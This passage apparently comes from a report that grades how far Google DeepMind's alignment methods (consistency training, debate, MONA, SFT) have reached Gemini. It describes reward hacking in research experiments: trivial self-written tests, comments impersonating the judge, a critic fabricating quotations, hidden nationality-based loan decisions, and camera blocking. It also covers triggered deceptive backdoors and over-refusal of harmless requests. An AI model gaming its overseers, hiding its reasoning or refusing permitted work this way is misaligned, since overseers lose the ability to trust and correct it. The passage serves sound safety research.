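Here *h* denotes the activations of the model in training, and *h*₀ denotes those of the original model, which stay fixed. The training aims to make the model process the question as if the addition were not there.

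The researchers tested both methods on four of Google's openly available Gemma models and on the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. They trained separate copies against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. The table shows the results for Gemini.

| Test | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
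| Answers general knowledge questions correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Gives in to jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Gives in to jailbreaks (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so refusals would probably rise less in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. BCT also had no clear advantage over conventional SFT that used responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. After that SFT, 11.2 per cent of the ClearHarm jailbreaks succeeded, but the model still answered 87.5 per cent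 of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

The sycophancy results are more relevant to misalignment, because Shah and colleagues count flattery as misaligned behaviour. The improvement was small for Gemini, which already resisted most wrong suggestions, and larger for the biggest Gemma 3 model, whose resistance rose from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent with BCT.

Consistency training can only spread good behaviour that the model already shows. If a model rewrites the failing test when it gets the plain request, there is no honest response to copy, and training could make the model cheat more consistently. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only the harmful requests that the model refused in their plain form.

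"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" suggests that BCT could simplify the training of production models and would be easier to adopt than ACT. The paper doesn't name any released model that uses either method, so the grade for consistency training is "tested on Gemini in research". Three of its authors, Irpan, Turner and Rohin Shah, also worked on the April 2025 proposals, so it is good evidence that Google DeepMind pursued this part of its research agenda.

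### From hostile inputs to misalignment

Shah and colleagues treat prompt injection separately from misalignment, as a way for outsiders to compromise an AI system through bad input even if the system isn't misaligned. They also worry about a model that misbehaves of its own accord. Such a model might, for example, behave well throughout training and turn harmful once it sees convincing evidence that it is in real use.

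To resist prompt injection, Gemini must keep to the user's request despite competing instructions, and a model that does this reliably might also be less likely to exceed a task's limits. The partial success with the calendar tool shows that the effects of such training can extend beyond the training examples. However, Google does not report testing whether the training made Gemini 2.5 less likely to cheat or deceive when no attacker was present.

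Each step of the loop is also harder to apply to misalignment. In the email scenario, the attacker has a definite goal, and a program can check whether the passport number was sent. A program could also detect an altered test file, but it couldn't easily detect a false answer that an expert would find convincing, so developers would first need a judge able to recognise the fault. The correct response is also clearer in the email scenario, because the user has already said what they want.

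A deceptive model could make the search even harder by misbehaving only on inputs that developers can't produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model whose trigger is the solution to a mathematical problem that is extremely hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A search over ordinary prompts would be unlikely to include the solution, so they suggest searching over the model's internal activations instead. Developers would create the internal state that corresponds to having seen the solution, then train the model to behave well in that state. They would have to exclude states in which the model believes its developers want the harmful action. Google hasn't reported using this technique on Gemini.

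If the loop stops finding failures, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model with methods that weren't used to train it. They also doubt that repeated searches will necessarily make the model robust, since each round might fix only the kind of failure that was easiest to find.

Independent experts have reached similar conclusions about adversarial training in general. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a review for governments, notes that the method generally needs examples of a failure to fix it, and that it can make language models less robust to some attacks not covered in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that adversarial training gives models limited robustness to attacks, and that no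 current training method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions.

Google's documents also link adversarial robustness mainly to misuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) places it under "Misuse Safeguards", with sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm. The report covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach in a separate alignment assessment. Google's efforts to train Gemini 4 to respect boundaries address those behaviours more directly than adversarial robustness does. Google has not disclosed whether it used adversarial training against Gemini 2.5's own misbehaviour.

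### Active learning and online training

The 2025 proposals include two other ways to choose training inputs. The first is active learning, which favours uncertain or important cases. For example, if a model were unsure whether a request to "make the tests pass" allowed it to edit the tests, developers could ask an expert to judge that case instead of labelling more easy ones.

It is hard to tell when a model is uncertain. Language models do not reliably report their own uncertainty, so Shah and colleagues discuss alternatives such as checking whether a model's answers keep the same meaning when the question changes slightly, or looking for signs of uncertainty in its activations. They also warn that standard active learning often fails when the aim is to find adversarial inputs.

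Google's automated red teaming gives some priority to important inputs by starting from current topics and past problems. But Google describes searching for responses that judges score badly, rather than for cases in which the model or the judge is unsure. An uncertainty-based search could easily miss failures in which the model is confidently wrong. Whether Google uses uncertainty to choose Gemini's training data is "not disclosed".

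The other is online training after deployment. Shah and colleagues see a possible "virtuous cycle" in which monitors detect suspicious behaviour and developers train later versions on it. But they call continual learning for large AI agents "a mostly open problem", partly because a model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones. A simpler alternative would be to repeat post-training with the new examples included, or to fine-tune the finished model on them. They also see value in quick fixes for particular failures, if developers can predict what else a fix might break.

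Google's use of past escalations in automated red teaming resembles the simpler alternative to online training. Some of those escalations probably came from real use, and the resulting examples can enter a later model's training data. This indirect route is "stated for Gemini in general". Online training in the stronger sense, where Google would keep updating a Gemini model while people use it, is "not disclosed".

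## Amplified oversight and debate

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so it can only teach what the judge can recognise. In the example of the failing date function, a programmer can see within seconds that an answer altered the test. Shah and colleagues give the harder case of an AI system that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted. If they approve it after a quick look, training rewards contracts that look right, even when they don't do what the client wanted.

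Amplified oversight uses AI to help the lawyers judge. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, could point them to a few faulty lines that they can check quickly. But the lawyers may not be able to tell whether the criticism is correct. Debate therefore adds a reply to the criticism, a reply to that reply, and so on, until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

### From question to reward

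Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate debate with a large change to a piece of software. One AI system writes the code and another reviews it. With invented details, a debate about the date function could go like this:

1. The question is whether the new function is correct. The coder claims that it is.
2. The reviewer objects that the function gives 29 February 2100 as a valid date, although 2100 is not a leap year.
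3. The coder replies that the function relies on a calendar library, and quotes documentation which says that the library handles such years.
4. The reviewer points out that the same documentation lists this feature as new in version 3, and claims that the company's servers run version 2.
5. The judge looks up the version on the servers, finds version 2 and decides for the reviewer.
6. The reviewer receives a reward of 1 and the coder a reward of 0. Training makes the coder less likely to write such code and the reviewer more likely to find such faults.

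The judge only had to check a version number, not understand the whole program.

Debate is meant to reward honesty because a dishonest debater must defend a false answer against any objection an opponent might raise. The judge follows a single line of argument, but the coder doesn't know in advance which line the reviewer will choose, so the safest strategy should be to write correct code and describe it truthfully. This works only if the judge can follow the arguments and lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Shah and colleagues treat the second condition as an open question.

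A dishonest debater might also contradict itself in different lines of argument. To counter this, researchers have proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it a direct question and hold it to the answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

A more serious problem arises when both debaters know an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows this is false but can't say which range to check.

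Such arguments also emerged unplanned in an earlier experiment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats them as the main reason a debate might fail to reach the answer a full examination would give.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the opponent's task. In prover-estimator debate, the prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the debate continues until a person can judge what remains.

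If a person judged the chosen subclaim immediately, the prover's reward would be

direction × (verdict − estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if too high. The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Calling the estimate too high also averages to zero, so the prover gains nothing on average from a flaw it can't find. The estimator can still rate the overall claim as false, because it can predict that one of the ten is wrong.

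An honest prover can identify which subclaims are true, so it can pick one that the estimator has underrated. The rewards grow each round so that the prover's gain when a person finally judges outweighs any earlier losses.

### What the proof assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an estimator can hold off a dishonest one without using vastly more computing power. The result depends on several conditions:

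- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim it introduces.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion.
- Each step has only a few subclaims, because the estimator's computing needs grow exponentially with their number.
- The human judgement at the end is correct.
- Training comes close to an equilibrium, in which the prover can't do much better against an estimator that responds well.

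Stability means that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two-thirds of them do. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

The size of ρ matters because an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The smaller this reward, the more computing power the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover from earning as much.

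The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even if they are correct, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the original main theorem. The proof does not establish whether real language models meet its conditions.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Google DeepMind had already tested simpler debates. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of questions with two possible answers. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

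| Type of task | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions where only the debaters see the article | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B as judge |
| Maths, logic and knowledge questions where everyone sees the same text | Debate better | Little or no gain for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro; worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Questions with images | Debate better | No significant difference |

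Debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Even then, judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they relied on debate. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant often argues for the wrong answer.

In a variant closer to real training, the AI system chose its own answer. In consultancy, it then convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. A reward based on debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce the model's existing mistakes. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues didn't train a model on the judge's verdicts, so they couldn't observe how training to win would change the debaters.

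People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while consultancy brought no improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

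### Help for human fact-checkers

How AI presents its help also affects people's judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and the majority vote of the human raters was correct for 80.6 per cent.

The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right on 60.5 per cent and the human majority on 71.3 per cent. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

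The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Only search results with selected quotations improved accuracy significantly. This evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when raters with this evidence handled the difficult sentences.

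Showing raters the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence caused overtrust. These raters did better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. A simple debate, in which the AI argued once for each verdict, avoided overtrust but didn't improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and they suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

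In a later round, when the raters had more experience, the evidence that had helped them earlier no longer gave them a significant advantage. Unaided raters were individually right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1 per cent. Showing raters the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall.

Combining human and AI judgements may also bring little benefit outside fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of items, which left little room for improvement.

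### Training a Gemini model through debate

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment that used debate to train a model. The researchers took a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge. The judge was not shown the correct answers, which were reserved for measuring results.

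In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward depended only on the judge's verdict. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

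| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between judging alone and using the correct answers. The gain at the peak was only about two percentage points, but avoiding the later decline is more valuable, because on tasks without known answers developers couldn't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

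Debate also gave the critic a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Adding a round in which the solver could reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

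In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the model went back to solving the problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned a harmful aim in training might be harder to correct. They haven't yet shown that debate reduces deception, or that it works where correctness is a matter of judgement.

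### Evidence of use in released models

Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the amplified oversight team's effort went into empirical work on debate that "has not been published yet". The training experiment appeared the following month and is presumably part of that work. Other parts may remain unpublished.

The July statement shows that Google DeepMind was following its 2025 plan to focus on debate, but does not indicate that debate had reached a product. This is some evidence that it had not, because Shah and Farquhar emphasise their team's shift towards production and name successes in other areas, such as tools that detect misuse from a model's internal activations. Under amplified oversight they list only research, including work on MONA, which rewards each step according to an overseer's approval.

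Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe their results as "an encouraging early step" and don't link the trained model to any release. The grade for debate is therefore "tested on Gemini in research". Google hasn't reported training Gemini with prover-estimator debate, so the grade for that version is "not disclosed".

### Whether Gemini's critic counts

The critic in Gemini's RL might be a simple form of amplified oversight. Its grades supplement human preferences, and it can apply its written rubric to far more responses than people could read. People presumably still decide what the rubric rewards.

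Research gives this view some support. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists AI critics and Constitutional AI among the proposed mechanisms for amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues also discuss Constitutional AI in their chapter on amplified oversight, between the discussions of human feedback and debate. Like Constitutional AI, Gemini's critic uses a model to apply written criteria.

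However, the AI critics in that literature often have a different role. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, critics pointed out bugs in code to human raters, who then caught more bugs. Google describes Gemini's critic as grading responses itself, and its grades are used in the reward. Google's description doesn't mention the critic helping people understand responses they couldn't otherwise judge.

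Google also doesn't describe a way to judge what the critic can't understand. If the critic misses a flaw in a response, a rubric won't reveal it, and training may reward it. The baseline in the August 2026 experiment had this weakness, because a single AI judge scored each solution without an opposing argument. In preliminary tests, setups with critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than that baseline. Gemini's critic might work better, since Google combines it with human preference data and may use a stronger model, but Google hasn't published a test of this.

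Jain and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind researchers adopted the term "amplified oversight" because the older term "scalable oversight" can also mean overseeing a large number of outputs. Gemini's critic clearly helps with overseeing many outputs, but Google hasn't shown that it helps with outputs too difficult for people to judge.

Google's use of critic feedback is graded "stated for a named model", but its use of that feedback as amplified oversight, in the sense of the 2025 proposals, is graded "not disclosed". The second grade should rise if a published rubric requires the critic to point out hidden flaws to a human judge, or if a test shows that the critic's scores stay accurate on work people can't assess unaided.

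## Myopic optimisation against multi-step reward hacking

Myopic optimisation limits what a model can gain by planning ahead, rather than trying to improve the judge as debate does. It targets a kind of reward hacking that can succeed even when a judge grades every action.

Suppose the programmer with the date function has no tests yet. The model writes ten tests and then the function, and part of its reward depends on how many tests the function passes. It could write the same easy test ten times, checking that 1 January is a valid date, and then write a function that accepts every date, valid or not. The tests are correct and the function passes them all, but it is useless.

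The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an unwanted strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are necessary for that reward but insufficient alone. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns the reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

Developers usually notice reward hacking and then correct the reward. Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because a model can use early actions to weaken later checks or to reach situations that people don't understand. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent multi-step hacks even when people can't detect them.

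### The two objectives

Ordinary RL trains a model to choose each action for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. At step *i*, it maximises the expected value of

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … up to the last step

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. A reward at the end of a task therefore reinforces the early actions that made it possible, such as writing easy tests.

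MONA maximises only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The approval, *A*ᵢ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The training is myopic because later rewards don't count. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks ahead, so a model can still learn long plans as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

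MONA needs only a small change to the training procedure. Developers let the model attempt the whole task, split the record of the attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train on each step separately. Obtaining good approval is harder than making this change.

### A two-step example

In this invented example, a grader scores the tests, and the code's reward is the share of those tests it passes. Later rewards keep their full weight, so *γ* is 1. The last column shows how the code does on thorough tests that the model never sees.

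| Tests the model writes | Grader's score | Reward for the code | Ordinary RL: value of the first step | MONA: value of the first step | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 70% |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 20% |

Ordinary RL favours the easy tests because the later reward outweighs the grader's lower score. MONA leaves that later reward out when training the test-writing step, so it favours the varied tests. The grader only has to rate easy tests as slightly less useful, and doesn't have to detect that the model could exploit them.

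If the grader gave both sets of tests 0.8, MONA would not favour either, and the model's choice would depend on its existing tendencies. If the grader scored the easy tests higher, MONA would train the model to write them.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA in three environments that they designed to make multi-step hacks possible and easy to see. In the two with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

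| Environment | Model | Multi-step hack | Result of ordinary RL | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Write trivial tests, then code that passes only those | Higher observed reward, worse code on independent tests | Lower observed reward, better code on independent tests |
| Loan applications | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary, then use it to decide | Near-perfect observed reward, decisions based on nationality | About the best score possible without nationality |
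| Camera Dropbox | Simple agents on a grid | Block a camera, then score twice | Higher observed reward, camera blocked | One score, as intended |

In the coding environment, a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash checked whether each test was valid and correct, but it had no instructions about how much of the problem the tests should cover. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL had learned to exploit this. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

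This set-up differs from normal training in two ways. The test score counted for only a tenth as much as the code reward, so a model lost little reward by writing poor tests. The researchers also told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it already coded too well for training to improve it much.

The loan applications were fictional. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was

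0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary RL model scored well above that, although a monitor found almost no reference to nationality in its summaries. The ordinary RL model had learned to describe the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

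In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, but the ordinary RL model still concealed it. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary RL can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task after the first box unless the agent blocks its view. An agent trained with MONA learned to push in one box and stop. MONA also corrected an agent that blocked the camera every time when training began, so it can remove a hack as well as prevent one.

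The researchers expected ordinary RL to produce a multi-step hack in an auction game, with two agents learning to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but ended up bidding competitively, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up. MONA's benefit in realistic tasks depends partly on how often ordinary RL produces such hacks there, and results from three environments built to encourage them can't establish that.

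### Where the approval comes from

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2025), co-author David Lindner said the grader in the coding experiment had probably favoured fuller sets of tests, even though its instructions covered only correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA model didn't write trivial tests. The team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone. Lindner considered the grader realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd without knowing how a model might exploit them.

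Filan raised a harder case, in which the overseer can predict that an action will lead to a high reward but not that it will do so improperly. A prediction market could create this problem in the loan environment. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would approve the hack. Lindner accepted the example but thought that an overseer would rarely predict the reward so well while failing to recognise how the model got it.

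Outcomes can easily influence approval. In one experiment in the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the grader's opinion of each summary with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval therefore has to depend on how promising an action looks before its outcome is known. A debate about the action could provide such approval if neither the debaters nor the judge saw the outcome.

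Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, the team added random errors to the approval and still found settings at which the agent did the task without hacking. Lindner told Filan that the errors did much less harm than he had expected. The team didn't test a consistent bias, which could be worse because it might repeatedly favour the first step of a hack.

### Limits and costs

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the coding environment, some models passed the tests by writing a special case for each one. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and correct because a single action gives the model fewer options, but this holds only if the steps are small enough to judge. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm. For an agent doing research,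 he suggested judging its approach after about an hour instead of its final result after a day.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that each step of a hack might look best to the overseer. A model might also acquire an unintended goal and pursue it over many steps, even though the training doesn't reward it for doing so.

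The main drawback of MONA is the loss of good plans that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because people would not have foreseen its value.

MONA can still produce a model that outperforms its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for the case where approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action. A model that optimises perfectly for this approval earns at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner also argues that people can often judge ideas they could not have produced, such as good research proposals from his students.

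Developers could try to recover some lost ability by letting training count rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead generally made the agent more capable, but beyond a certain point it began to block the camera. The relationship is not always so orderly. Lindner described a counterexample from the paper with roughly these rewards:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after 1 step | Total after 2 steps | Total after 3 steps |
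|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

Training favours the upper path when it counts one step or all three, but the lower path when it counts two. Developers therefore can't assume that a slightly longer horizon will improve a model.

Approval also costs money, because someone or something has to judge every step. Lindner told Filan that MONA might offset part of this cost by helping a model find good early actions sooner, but he considered MONA's overall efficiency an open question.

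### A follow-up with learned approval

Farquhar and colleagues released their Camera Dropbox code, and Heath, an independent researcher, built on it in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Heath first checked the team's published data for neural-network agents. Ordinary RL had produced hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent with MONA. This check confirmed the published results but did not repeat the training.

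Heath then replaced the near-ideal approval with approval from simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that usually fails has few opportunities to hack. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most settings had only one run. The results don't show whether learned approval would work with full training, and they don't cover the two language-model environments.

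### Evidence of use in Gemini

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues, who invented MONA, advised against using it on the AI systems of the time. They wrote that those systems posed limited risks and that developers should first improve their monitoring and detection of reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who could not accept even rare hidden failures and didn't trust their monitors to catch them. In the comments on the blog post, a team member wrote that "you probably don't want to use MONA" while serious reward hacking was still uncommon.

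The April 2025 proposals therefore included MONA, a method that some of their own authors considered premature. This is good evidence that Google had not adopted it as a general defence by early 2025, but weaker evidence about later models, because the advice depended on how capable the systems were and how much harm they could do.

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar, who both co-authored the MONA paper, still listed MONA only as research. In another comment on the blog post, a team member wrote that the core group behind the paper had moved on to other work and would not test MONA on more realistic tasks soon.

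Some of Gemini's training may nevertheless resemble MONA. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically train a model on one response at a time. Feedback from a human or critic can include a guess about how useful the response will be later, but rewards from later in the conversation don't count. This is standard practice for chatbots, so it isn't evidence that Google adopted myopic optimisation to prevent misalignment.

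The difference matters more for tasks in which Gemini takes many actions with tools, and Google included such tasks in the training of Gemini 2.5. If a reward for the finished task reinforces every earlier action, the model can benefit from a multi-step hack. Google's phrase for Gemini 3 Pro, "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", could describe either method. The grade for MONA is therefore "tested on Gemini in research", based on the experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

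To show adoption, Google would have to state for a named model that later rewards did not count towards earlier actions and that the approval did not depend on observed outcomes. A statement that Google rewards individual steps would not be enough to raise the grade, because developers often reward each step and still train the model to maximise the total, as ordinary RL did in the MONA experiments. Readers would also need to know how much work counted as one step, since a model that can complete a whole project in a single step has many opportunities to hack within it.

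## Supervised fine-tuning as a source of Gemini's alignment

Debate and MONA change how reinforcement learning rewards a model. Research Google DeepMind published in June 2026 suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the preceding stage, has more influence than reinforcement learning on how safely recent Gemini models behave.

The use of SFT is graded "stated for a named model" because the Gemini 3 Pro card lists it among the model's safety measures. The card doesn't show how much SFT contributes compared with RL, a question that Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team has investigated.

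### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

The team started with copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through pretraining only. It trained them on the Gemini SFT mixture, Google's collection of example responses, and stopped there. It then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through RL. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes five groups of tests:

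| Test | What the model faces | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV, a published benchmark | A task with strong pressure to perform and a rule that gets in the way | Whether the model breaks the rule |
| Alignment dilemmas | A single prompt that poses a dilemma, adapted from the auditing tool Petri | How often the model chooses wrongly, and how often it shows awareness of being in a test |
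| Safety | Harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful | Unsafe answers and unjustified refusals |
| Reward hacking | A program to speed up, timed by a script that the model can't edit | How often the model cheats |
| User prompts | 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers | How often certain behaviours appear in the model's reasoning or answers |

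The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" across the tests. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT together, rather than later stages such as RL, produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They had not expected this result. They limit the claim to Gemini and add that it may not hold for future versions.

The reward hacking test most closely resembles the example of the failing date function. RL on programming tasks could have taught Gemini to cheat more, and critic feedback could have taught it to cheat less, but a model trained with neither behaved much like the finished model.

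### What the comparison can establish

As a reader pointed out in the comments, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained isn't yet an assistant, so it is hard to test in the same way. A better check is to train the same pretrained model on different SFT data, which the team did in a later experiment.

Similar scores also don't mean that RL had no effect. Suppose an SFT-only model cheats on 10 per cent of programming tasks, RL on such tasks raises the rate to 15 per cent, and critic feedback brings it back to 10. The production model would then match the SFT-only model, even though critic feedback prevented a third of the cheating. To detect the effect of the critic feedback, Google would have to train a model without it and keep the rest of the RL the same.

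Another reader suggested that Google's safety RL might be ineffective. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how language models acquire values in post-training, offers some support for this. It found that SFT sets a model's values and that later training on widely used preference data hardly changes them, because the preferred and rejected responses express similar values. When the responses differed much more in the values they expressed, preference training overrode the values from SFT. The Gemini result may therefore reflect weak safety signals in Google's RL rather than a limit on what RL can do.

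The tests may also miss changes that RL makes. Each alignment dilemma is a single prompt, but some faults appear only in a long conversation or task. The results from real user prompts are noisy, since the team expects many of the behaviours its AI graders flagged to be false alarms.

### Why filtering the training data failed

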